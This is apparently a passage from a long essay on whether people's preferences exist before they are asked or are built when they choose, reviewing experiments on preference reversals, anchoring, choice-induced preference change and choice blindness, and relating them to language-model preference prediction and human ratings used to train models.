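GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice between two stories more accurately than another person's choice did, largely because it was good at picking the more popular story. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, without random error, an average of 80% of people would prefer the same story in each pair. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% after reasoning, each with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A model that gets better at identifying the majority's preference gets worse at predicting the choices of the 20% who prefer the other story.

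Predicting people's choices more accurately does not guarantee a better measure of how strong their preferences are. The researchers calculated how much income people would trade for a longer life. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its answers gave an estimate 44% higher than the human one, a gap that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices slightly better, but the estimate was 126% higher than the human one.

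Abdel Haq and colleagues also tried to tailor the predictions to individuals. They gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with answers to eight questions about attitudes to subjects such as risk, money and long life. The correlation between the model's choices and the person's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly, and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The personal details changed many of the model's choices without making them much more accurate. The researchers say they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals. Park's twins did better, perhaps because long interviews contain more useful information than eight answers, but the two studies also used very different tests.

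When people saw the same pair of stories again, they made a different choice about a quarter of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that each person has fixed preferences and sometimes answers at random, which implies that about 30% of answers are random. But people could be just as inconsistent if they formed a new preference at each reading. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a better model would find preferences that GPT-5.4 missed, or whether people had no fixed preference between some of the stories.

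### What a ranking leaves out

Even an accurate ranking may miss much of what matters to a person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preference is a "thin" concept, because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Values such as beauty, humour and health are "thick", because they describe things as well as evaluating them. Suppose Ana and a colleague both prefer the new job, Ana for the interesting work and the colleague for the higher pay. If the firm then offers them a duller post at a still higher salary, they may choose differently, and we can't tell from their shared ranking of the first two jobs which of them will take it.

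The best reply is to put the values into the utility function. A machine could score each job for interest, pay and closeness to family, and learn how much weight Ana gives to each. With enough varied choices to learn from, it could distinguish her from her colleague. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* grants that this approach has much in its favour but makes two objections. One is that some values are too complex to treat as simple features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, a machine has to work out what the other person is trying to do. This objection seems answerable, since a feature can be the output of a complicated calculation.

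The other objection is harder to answer. A utility function gives every option a number, so it implies that one of any two options is better or that they are exactly equal. If Ana has no settled way to weigh interesting work against time with her sister, the function will supply one anyway. The paper proposes modelling decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options by each of their values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. The second stage can leave some options unranked. A model built this way could represent Ana's values as not yet settling the matter, where a standard utility function would represent her as preferring the job.

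## Preferences constructed at the moment of asking

If Ana already ranks one life above the other, different ways of asking her should reveal the same ranking. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tested this idea by asking people about the same options in two ways, and the answers often conflict. Many psychologists conclude that people construct their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

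### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of bets.

| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

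About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the students, 127 (73%) always asked more for the long shot when they had chosen the safer bet of a pair. The students rated their preferences for the safer bets just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't, so they hadn't chosen those bets out of indifference.

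Suppose a student chooses a safer bet over a long shot, then asks $4 for the safer bet and $6 for the long shot. No single ranking of the two bets can produce both the choice and the prices.

1. His choice ranks the safer bet above the long shot.
2. His selling price is the sum he would be equally happy to have instead of the bet. So he ranks the long shot level with $6, and the safer bet level with $4.
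3. He would rather have $6 than $4.
4. So he ranks the long shot above the safer bet, which contradicts his choice.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried to fit a model in which each person has one true ranking and makes random errors in both tasks. No error rates could reproduce the results, so the kind of noise the logistic choice rule allows doesn't explain them.

In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money after being reminded of their earlier answers. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic circulated, one student three times chose a near-certain 400 points over 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600, but his final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the long shot. Anyone could exploit these answers by selling him the long shot for 550, swapping it for the safer bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He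 would lose 150 points, and the trades could then be repeated. When the researchers pressed 11 of the students about their reversals, six changed some answers after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this trick. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people completed the game with their own money. One pair of bets offered a 7 in 12 chance of winning 17 chips or a 2 in 12 chance of winning 97. Players chose the safer bet of a pair 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the long shot higher. The predicted reversals also occurred 76% of the time with bets that lose money on average. This makes it less likely that players asked high prices because they hoped to bargain or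 wanted to keep playing, since those motives would have worked against the predicted reversals on the losing bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between bets offers no such starting point, so people compare them feature by feature. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, people were more likely to price the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the other bet's, but the relative size of the prize had no effect on their choices. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices. One student, asked about his price for a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning, admitted he had been thinking about the points and not the odds.

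A defender of the evidential view can reply that two conflicting answers show only that at least one is wrong. Perhaps choices reflect a ranking that people already have, and prices distort it. The first group of students did overprice the long shots, asking an average of $3.56 more than the bets' expected value, while pricing the safer bets about right. But the defender needs an independent reason to trust the choices, which also had quirks.

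### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed six products to 55 business students. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay for it, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The digits had nothing to do with the products' value, but students with higher digits offered much more.

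| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of digits | Average offer, highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

In stating these prices, the students also ranked the products against money. Offered the keyboard or $40, a typical student with high digits would have taken the keyboard, while a typical student with low digits would have taken the money. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

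Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Her range doesn't determine whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle. If she happens to say yes, her answer becomes a precedent, and she will then price both bottles at $25 or more, with the rare one higher. On this account, she had no settled ranking of wine against money until she gave that first answer.

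In other experiments, the researchers paid people to listen to unpleasant noises, after letting them hear a sample. People who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap didn't close over nine rounds. In another experiment, social security digits changed how much people charged to hear a noise but not where they ranked it among nuisances such as missing a bus. The anchor seems to have affected how people converted annoyance into money, but not how they compared annoyances.

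Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for similar products and none for lotteries. In the original experiment with products, the correlations between digits and prices ran from about 0.32 to 0.52. Fudenberg and colleagues found correlations from −0.11 to 0.21 for selling prices, and close to zero for all buying prices. They ran their experiments in a laboratory instead of a classroom, and they acknowledge that such changes might explain the difference.

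Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated one of the noise experiments and found a 29% gap that could have been due to chance. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, object that this result was too imprecise to count as a failed replication, because it was compatible with both no effect and a large one. They also describe successful replications, including one that Uri ran with his students.

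In September 2026, a journal retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that Ariely had co-written, which is a further reason to rely on independent replications. The retraction came after Uri and his colleagues found signs that someone had tampered with the data. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* quotes Ariely as saying that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened. This was his second retraction, and neither concerns the anchoring paper, but the evidence for anchored prices is now weaker than the evidence for preference reversals. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the betting experiment in 1979, hoping to show that reversals didn't matter for economics, and found them again.

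### How someone might build a preference

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people work out an answer when asked, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have, and that the question affects which method they use. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had earlier compared possible views of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On Slovic's account, people are more like the third umpire, at least when a question is unfamiliar or involves a difficult trade-off.

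Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, describes one way people could construct preferences when asked. On this theory, people answer a question about value by asking themselves a series of smaller questions. Earlier questions bring more reasons to mind, and those reasons make it harder to think of others later. The order of the questions therefore affects the answer, even for someone who could recall the same reasons in other circumstances.

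Johnson and his colleagues developed the theory to explain why people usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Someone selling a mug thinks first about why she might keep it, while a buyer thinks first about why he might do without it. To test this, they had people list their thoughts and scored the order from −1 (every reason against owning the item came first) to 1 (every reason in favour came first). Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When they told people to consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared.

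Ana may think first of the work and the salary if her new employer asks what attracts her to the job, but she will think first of her sister if her mother asks what she would miss. She might answer both sincerely and rank the jobs differently each time. Query theory implies only that she hadn't already combined her reasons into a ranking. It doesn't imply that she invents the reasons, since she loved her sister before either conversation. Someone who holds the evidential view could say that her true ranking is the one she would reach by giving every reason its proper weight. But that assumes her reasons have proper weights before she settles on them, which is the point in dispute.

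### Preferences that experience uncovers

In 1996 Plott proposed an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. Someone's first answers in an unfamiliar task may be impulsive or confused, but should become more consistent as she learns how the task works and what she wants from it. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a similar defence of standard economics, according to which an average person with enough experience has fairly fixed preferences for common goods.

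Some evidence suggests that experience reduces inconsistencies in people's choices. James Cox and David Grether found that preference reversals largely disappeared when people priced the same bets several times in one kind of auction. John List gave visitors to a sports-card show one of two collectibles and offered to swap it for the other. Inexperienced visitors usually kept what they had, but experienced traders were much more willing to swap.

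People's answers can become more consistent because they discover a preference they already had or because they build one and stick to it, so consistency alone doesn't show discovery. A better test is whether people who start from different anchors end up naming similar prices. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid on how much they would be paid to listen to noises. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started with a high anchor stayed well above those that had started with a low one. They also note that people in Cox and Grether's auction adjusted their bids in response to the market price, so some of the improvement in consistency there may have come from copying. However, the noise auctions involved only 53 students, and few people have any experience of setting a price for listening to a loud whistle.

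In "Will I like a 'medium' pillow?" (2008), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson defended a different kind of prior preference. He accepted that people often construct preferences, but argued that they also have inherent ones, which may lie dormant until people encounter the right product. A shopper might choose a soft pillow because the shop displayed it between a very soft one and a firm one. After a week of sleeping badly, she may find she prefers firm pillows, and it's natural to think that something about her made this true before she went shopping.

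Construction explains preference reversals better than discovery does. Lichtenstein and Slovic used the form of the question to predict which way people would reverse, and a hidden ranking gives no reason to expect that pattern unless the pricing task happens to distort the ranking that way. Construction also explains why changing the order of people's thoughts changes the prices they give. Discovery better explains why almost everyone valued the keyboard above the trackball, why anchors often fail to move prices for familiar products, and why some anomalies fade with practice. Simonson's theory explains how a person can be disappointed by something she chose confidently.

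These explanations can be compatible, because a disposition to enjoy something is not yet an all-things-considered preference for it. Ana may be disposed to love the new city, as Simonson would expect, without having decided how much that matters compared with living near her sister. Plott's hypothesis is harder to apply to her than to a trader at a card show, because she can't take the job repeatedly and learn from the results. Even if she takes it once, the experience may change her tastes as well as reveal them.

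### Ratings used to train language models

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the human judgements developers use to train language models often don't reflect genuine preferences. It sorts responses by how much information they carry about people's values. Non-attitudes carry none, because the person has no opinion and answers only to complete the task. Constructed preferences carry some, but they depend on what happened to stand out when the question was asked. Genuine preferences carry the most, and should stay fairly stable over time and across different wordings. A separate category covers measurement artefacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the question.

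Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets: PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. In PluriHarms, they compared people's ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. About 71% of these pairs of ratings were within 15 points, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

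Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract mistakenly describes this gap as the shift produced by filtering out inconsistent raters. If the groups were equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half as much.

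High ratings could themselves make a person look consistent, since someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely give two ratings 15 points apart. The gap therefore might not mean that people with genuine preferences see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or reweighting the data would produce better models.

Consistency is an imperfect sign of a genuine preference. Ariely and colleagues argue that a person's first answer may be arbitrary and her later ones consistent with it. If she remembered her rating of a prompt and repeated it, she would pass a test of stability without having had a view beforehand. Inconsistent answers also don't necessarily show that someone has no values at stake. One rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps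 because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both reactions could reflect things the rater cares about.

### Building a preference without choosing

Even if people often build preferences when asked for them, choosing may not be what builds them. The students who priced bets implicitly ranked them without choosing between them, and their choices often contradicted that ranking. The people who listed reasons for keeping or selling an item arrived at a value by thinking about it. The raters in PRISM gave scores, and could have constructed a view of a reply without choosing anything.

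These experiments support the idea that Ana may have no ranking of the two jobs until something prompts her to form one, but the prompt need not be a choice between them. Scoring each job out of ten for her preference model might be enough. To find out whether choosing has any further effect, researchers need to compare people who choose between two options with people who evaluate the same options just as carefully but never choose.

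## Experiments on whether choosing changes preferences

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published the first experiment using what psychologists now call the free-choice paradigm. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the whole set again. The second time, they usually rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. This is the spreading of alternatives, which researchers calculate as follows:

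Spread = (chosen − rejected, after the choice) − (chosen − rejected, before the choice)

Suppose Ana rates two posters 6 and 5 out of 10, takes the first, and later rates them 7 and 4. The gap has grown from 1 to 3, so the spread is 2. If she had taken the second poster and later rated both 6, the chosen poster would have gone from one point behind to level, a spread of 1.

For fifty years, most psychologists explained spreading by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts and actions conflict. Ana is uncomfortable at having given up a poster with lovely colours, and she can ease the discomfort by deciding that the colours were a bit garish. If this explanation is right, her choice changed her preference, as the causal view holds.

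### Spreading without any change of preference

Chen and Risen's *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* showed that these experiments would find spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana's true values for two posters are 7 and 5, but her ratings are imprecise and she first rates both at 6. She chooses the poster she likes more, and later happens to rate them accurately, at 7 and 5. The spread is (7 − 5) − (6 − 6) = 2, although how much she likes each poster hasn't changed. Her choice only showed in which direction her first ratings were wrong.

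Chen and Risen prove that this happens on average whenever people's ratings and choices both partly reflect their preferences and the ratings are imperfect. In outline, the proof has four steps.

1. Many people rate item A above item B by the same gap, and their preferences stay fixed. If they all rate the items again, the average gap will be about the same.
2. Some of them choose A and some choose B. Because choices partly reflect preferences, those who choose A tend to like it more, relative to B, than those who choose B.
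3. So when they rate the items again, the average gap is larger than before among those who choose A, and smaller among those who choose B.
4. Researchers count a larger gap as spreading for people who chose A, and a smaller gap as spreading for people who chose B. Both groups therefore show positive spreading.

A study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys had a similar problem. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom found three items that a child seemed to like equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected item against the third. Children picked the rejected item 37% of the time. When the experimenter instead gave them one of the first two items at random, they picked the other one over the third 53% of the time. Fixed preferences could produce a figure close to 37%, even if turning an item down didn't make children like it less. A child with a fixed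 ranking who chooses A over B must rank the items ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C only in the first. If the three rankings are equally common, such children will pick B a third of the time.

Chen and Risen changed the order of the stages to separate the effect of choosing from the information that a choice reveals. They asked students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and the other half did so afterwards. If choosing causes all the spreading, the students who chose afterwards should have shown none.

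| Average spread, in ranks | Chose before ranking again | Chose after ranking again |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But the students made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they picked, so they may have felt little need to justify any particular choice. In the second experiment, students knew they would receive the print they chose. The difference was larger, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

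### The effect that remains

Other researchers then repeated the free-choice experiment with corrections for this error. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants, and estimated an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect. If spreading is normally distributed in both groups, an effect of this size means that a randomly picked person who had already chosen would show more spreading than a randomly picked person who hadn't about 61% of the time.

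The difference between the groups in Chen and Risen's second experiment was about 0.38 standard deviations, almost the same as the later average. The experiment was probably too small to confirm a modest effect.

The meta-analysis is strong evidence for the causal view, but it doesn't show which part of choosing is responsible. A student who chooses between the prints she ranked 7th and 9th also looks at them again, side by side, and thinks about how they differ. Students who choose later do this only after their second ranking. Reversing the stages therefore controls for what a choice reveals, but not for the extra thought involved.

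### Choices that need no thought

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested the effect of choosing when there was almost nothing to think about. They offered people pairs of lotteries in which one was plainly better. For one of their eight target lotteries, the options could look like this:

| Lottery | Chance of the higher prize | Higher prize | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
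| Target | 32% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
| Plainly worse than the target | 27% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
| Plainly better than the target | 37% | £4.70 | £1.50 |
| Rival | 38% | £3.70 | £1.70 |

One group saw each target next to a worse lottery, so they chose the target, while the other group saw it next to a better one, so they rejected it. This let the researchers randomly assign people's choices without deceiving them, and those choices revealed only that people like money. Everyone then chose between each target and its rival, a real trade-off between a bigger prize and a safer one. Finally, the researchers played out one of each person's chosen lotteries and paid the winnings.

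The group that had chosen the targets picked them against the rivals an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and the group that had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. If choosing a lottery makes it more attractive, the first group should have picked them more often. People who had never seen the targets before picked them 6.06 times. On each of the four hardest pairs, where people were most evenly split, the first two groups differed by at most three percentage points.

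Alós-Ferrer and Granic's null result is convincing because they registered their plan in advance and analysed 586 people, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one Enisman and colleagues estimated. They left out 132 people who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once, but including them did not change the result.

Both findings can be right, because the lottery players gave up nothing when they made their first choices. Someone who chooses between two prints she likes about equally has competing attractions to weigh and regrets to explain away, while someone who takes a 37% chance of £4.70 over a 32% chance has neither. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that their result doesn't cover choices with trade-offs, and that how to test those in economic settings is still an open problem.

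The experiments also differ in other ways. The lotteries had stated odds and prizes, while the appeal of an art print is much vaguer. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also measured later choices, whereas free-choice experiments usually measure ratings or rankings. We can't be sure that the missing trade-off explains the null result until someone varies only the trade-off. But the result counts against the idea that selecting something is always enough to make a person like it more.

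### Values that change during deliberation

If trade-offs matter, preferences may change while people are still weighing the options. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) defend this idea in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. People chose the snack they had valued more highly only 64% of the time. The researchers suspected that many of the remaining choices reflected values that had changed, whereas on the Boltzmann model those choices were all mistakes.

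They tested this with a simple algorithm that starts from the stated values. After each choice, it raises the chosen snack's value by a fixed amount and lowers the rejected snack's value by the same amount. The amount that best explained people's choices averaged $0.18. Suppose someone values biscuits at $1.50 and crisps at $1.40, but chooses the crisps. The algorithm lowers the value of the biscuits to $1.32 and raises that of the crisps to $1.58, so it now predicts that she will probably choose the crisps again. The updated values explained people's choices better than the stated ones did. They also better explained how long people took to decide, although the researchers hadn't used decision times to calculate them.

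Zylberberg and colleagues tested whether each snack had a fixed value that people reported badly at the start, with the algorithm gradually correcting the reports, as Chen and Risen's criticism might suggest. They ran the algorithm backwards, from the last choice to the first. If the values were fixed, the order shouldn't matter, but the algorithm worked better forwards. People were also more likely to repeat a choice between the same two snacks when they made fewer other choices in between. The forward version had the same advantage in a second dataset but not in a third, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

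We can't infer from the $0.18 figure how much choosing a snack raises its value. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that each choice depends on a state of mind that outlasts it. Seeing French fries may make someone realise that she wants something salty, for example, and the craving may then affect her next few choices. They built a second model in which a snack's value drifts while the person considers it, and resumes from the same point when the snack appears again. Choosing has no effect of its own in this model. But when the researchers applied their algorithm to choices simulated by the model, it still estimated that chosen snacks gained value, by amounts similar to those in the real data. So the person who picked the crisps may have come to like them more because she chose them, or her liking may have grown while she was deciding and led to the choice.

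Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, make a similar case about ratings. In sequential-sampling models, a person gathers small pieces of evidence about the options until one is far enough ahead. Lee and Pezzulo imagine someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. When she has to choose, taste doesn't decide between them, so she thinks about health and picks the orange. Health is still on her mind when she rates the snacks again, so she rates the orange higher. Her ratings have spread apart without her having to justify her choice to herself.

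They compared simulations with data from 457 people who had rated and chosen between snacks. People's ratings spread by 0.08 on average when the choice was difficult and didn't spread when it was easy. All the models reproduced this difference, including one in which noise was the only source of spreading, much as Chen and Risen would expect. But people's ratings also spread more when each snack was better in a different way, for example when one was tastier and the other more nutritious. Only the models that tracked pleasure and nutrition separately reproduced that pattern.

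Lee and Pezzulo's simulations show that deliberation could cause spreading, but their conclusion that such models can fully explain it without cognitive dissonance seems too strong. For difficult choices, the simulated spread was between 0.23 and 0.31, about three or four times too large. Lee and Pezzulo also had to calculate it from the evidence at the end of deliberation, because they knew of no model of how people rate items afterwards. Justifying a choice after making it might add to the spreading that deliberation causes.

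A defender of the evidential view can accept much of this. Perhaps the person who chose the orange always cared about her health, and thinking longer just helped her see which snack she preferred. Some sequential-sampling models assume this. Lee and Pezzulo object that in these models the options start out level and can only move apart, whereas real ratings sometimes move closer together. But they acknowledge that this objection fails if the models allow for different first impressions. Choices and ratings alone do not seem enough to show whether she came to care more about her health while deliberating or cared that much all along.

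### Believing that one chose

Researchers at Lund University have found a way to separate choosing something from believing one chose it. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, and then asked why they had chosen it. People usually didn't notice the switch, and explained why they had chosen a face they had just rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness, and have since found it with the taste of jam, the smell of tea and opinions on moral questions.

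*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) investigated whether the trick affects later preferences. Forty people chose between the two faces in each of 15 pairs, and the experimenters swapped the photographs for three pairs per person. People noticed 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% when they rated the faces. In a further 13% of cases, they said at the end of the experiment that something had seemed odd. After this first round, they chose between all the pairs again, with no swaps, and then rated every face separately.

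| | Chose the same face again | Final rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% | 1.2 |
| Swap, all cases | 56.6% | 0.2 |
| Swap, unnoticed | 43.8% | 0.09 |
| Swap, noticed | 82.5% | 0.5 |

People rated the faces on a ten-point scale, and the rating gap is the score of the face they originally chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The gap shrank mostly because people who had received the rejected face came to rate it higher.

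Chen and Risen's argument can't explain these results. The experimenters decided which photographs to swap, and a person's original choice was evidence that she preferred the face she had chosen to the one she was given. If her preference had stayed fixed and she had reported it imperfectly, her later answers should have favoured her original choice as strongly after a swap as without one. The difference between noticed and unnoticed swaps may be misleading, though, because people who strongly preferred one face were perhaps more likely to notice that it was missing and would have chosen it again anyway. Comparing all swaps with no swaps avoids this problem.

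Similar effects can last for at least a week. In two experiments, the first with 140 people, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people about political issues and then gave them false feedback about their answers. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* reports that their attitudes changed lastingly. An earlier study, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, found that the changes persisted about a week later and were clearest in people who had been free to confabulate, that is, to sincerely give reasons for an answer that wasn't theirs.

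Giving reasons therefore seems to contribute to the effect. Someone who has just explained why she supports a tax has thought of arguments for it and may remember them next week. That would fit query theory, according to which the reasons that come to mind first shape a person's answer. In the experiment with faces, people also spent time holding the photograph they received and explaining the choice, so believing they had chosen it may not have been the only thing that changed their preferences.

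But choosing may change preferences even in infants too young to put their reasons into words. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants, who showed a change in preference like the one found in adults. According to the study, neither an attraction to novelty nor what the infants already thought of the options could explain their choices. If so, choosing can affect preferences without much experience of making decisions or a developed self-image to protect.

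### Changing a preference and constituting one

Because of these effects, a preference model trained on past choices can become outdated. If deliberating about the job changes how much Ana values interesting work, an estimate made on Monday may be wrong by Friday. A model can learn such changes if they are regular. Zylberberg and colleagues' algorithm is a simple preference model, and it explained choices better because it updated the values after each one. A model would have more trouble predicting how Ana's preferences would develop once it started choosing for her, because all its data would come from when she deliberated for herself.

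Evidence that choosing changes preferences isn't enough to show that choices partly constitute them. Exercise, for example, causes fitness without being part of what fitness is. The students had already ranked the prints before they chose between their 7th and 9th, and choosing seems to have moved those two somewhat further apart in their rankings.

Choice blindness counts against the claim that a person must choose an option to prefer it. Some people came to favour a face they had never chosen, so choosing it can't have been part of what made their preference real. Someone who holds the constitutive view might reply that these people settled their preference in another way, by accepting the photograph as their choice and defending it. But then the important step is endorsing an option, and Ana could endorse the job after her preference model had accepted it for her. It is unclear whether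 this would affect her in the same way, because the people in these experiments thought they had made the choice themselves.

The constitutive view is also mainly about people who have no ranking before they choose, and a rating scale can't identify them. When Ana rates two posters at 6, she may prefer one and report it badly, like them equally, or not have ranked them yet. If she takes one and later rates them 7 and 5, the spread is 2 whichever of these was true. Chen and Risen's control condition can show whether bad reporting explains all the spreading in a group, but not whether choosing changed a preference people already had or gave them one for the first time.

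## Deciding, predicting and planning

The experiments on choice measured how much people liked things before and after they chose. But choosing also settles what a person will do, and can do so even if her likes stay the same. Several philosophers argue that settling what to do is a different act from predicting what one will do, however good the evidence for the prediction. Suppose Ana opens her preference model on Wednesday and reads that she will accept the job. The model has never been wrong about her, and she has until Friday to reply.

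### Two ways of knowing what one will do

Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, argue that a person can become certain of her own future actions either from evidence or by deciding. Ana knows from experience that she will wake before seven on Saturday. She can become certain that she will visit her sister on Sunday by deciding to go, and her grounds are then her reasons for going. If she claimed, before deciding, to know from evidence about her habits what she would do on Sunday, Hampshire and Hart think she would be treating the visit as at least partly outside her control.

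In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how the speaker would justify them. "I am going to be sick" is an estimate, supported by symptoms. "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, which the speaker would defend by explaining what makes a walk worthwhile. She also compares a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following him. If the goods don't match the lists, the detective's mistake is in what he wrote, while the shopper's is in what he bought. The forecast from Ana's model is like the detective's list, so it was wrong if she turns the job down. Her decision is like the shopper's list, so if she decides to accept and then forgets to post the letter, the mistake is in what she did.

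Richard Moran develops the contrast in his book *Authority and Estrangement*. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) distinguishes the theoretical question "What was I about to do?", which a person answers by discovering a state of mind she already had, from the deliberative question "What am I going to do now?", which she answers by deciding. Beliefs are similar. If someone asks Ana whether she thinks it will rain, she normally looks at the sky rather than examining her own psychology. Moran calls this transparency, because she answers a question about her mind by answering one about the world.

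The argument against replacing Ana's decision with a forecast has four steps.

1. While Ana is deciding, she is asking what to do, and considerations for and against the job bear on the answer.
2. The forecast rests on evidence about Ana, such as her past choices.
3. Evidence that she will do something is not in itself a reason to do it.
4. So the forecast doesn't answer her question, and believing it is not the same as deciding.

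The third step needs testing. If the model bases its forecast on the fact that Ana was always happier after moving somewhere new, the forecast gives her indirect evidence that the job is a good idea. But if it bases the same forecast on her habit of giving in whenever someone sets a deadline, the forecast is equally reliable but gives her no reason to take the job. Even in the first case, the reason to take the job is her past happiness, which she could learn about without a forecast. She could also adopt the rule of doing whatever the model predicts, much as she might toss a coin, but she would then be making a decision and using the forecast as her cue.

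Someone who holds the evidential view can accept all four steps. Ana may think only about the jobs and her sister, and her conclusion may still reveal a ranking she had all along. The argument shows that she can't decide by predicting, but it doesn't show that she lacked a preference beforehand.

### A forecast handed to the person it describes

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay saw a further problem with telling someone what she will choose. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines a person choosing between porridge and prunes, and an observer who knows everything about her brain and can predict what it will do next. His prediction may be perfect as long as he keeps it to himself. But if he shows it to her, her brain is no longer in the state he based it on. If he revises the prediction to allow for this, showing her the revised version changes her brain again,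 and so on without end. MacKay concludes that the prediction becomes for her just "an invitation to choose how to act". A sneeze that has already begun to build is different, because she could not prevent it even if she read a prediction of it.

In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), MacKay adds that a description of her brain could be accurate for the silent observer, but she would be wrong to believe it, because believing it would make it out of date. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he contrasts this with predicting an eclipse. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data is logically committed to accepting the predicted date, whether they like it or not. MacKay calls this unconditional assent, and he denies that a person is committed to it when the prediction is of her own free choice.

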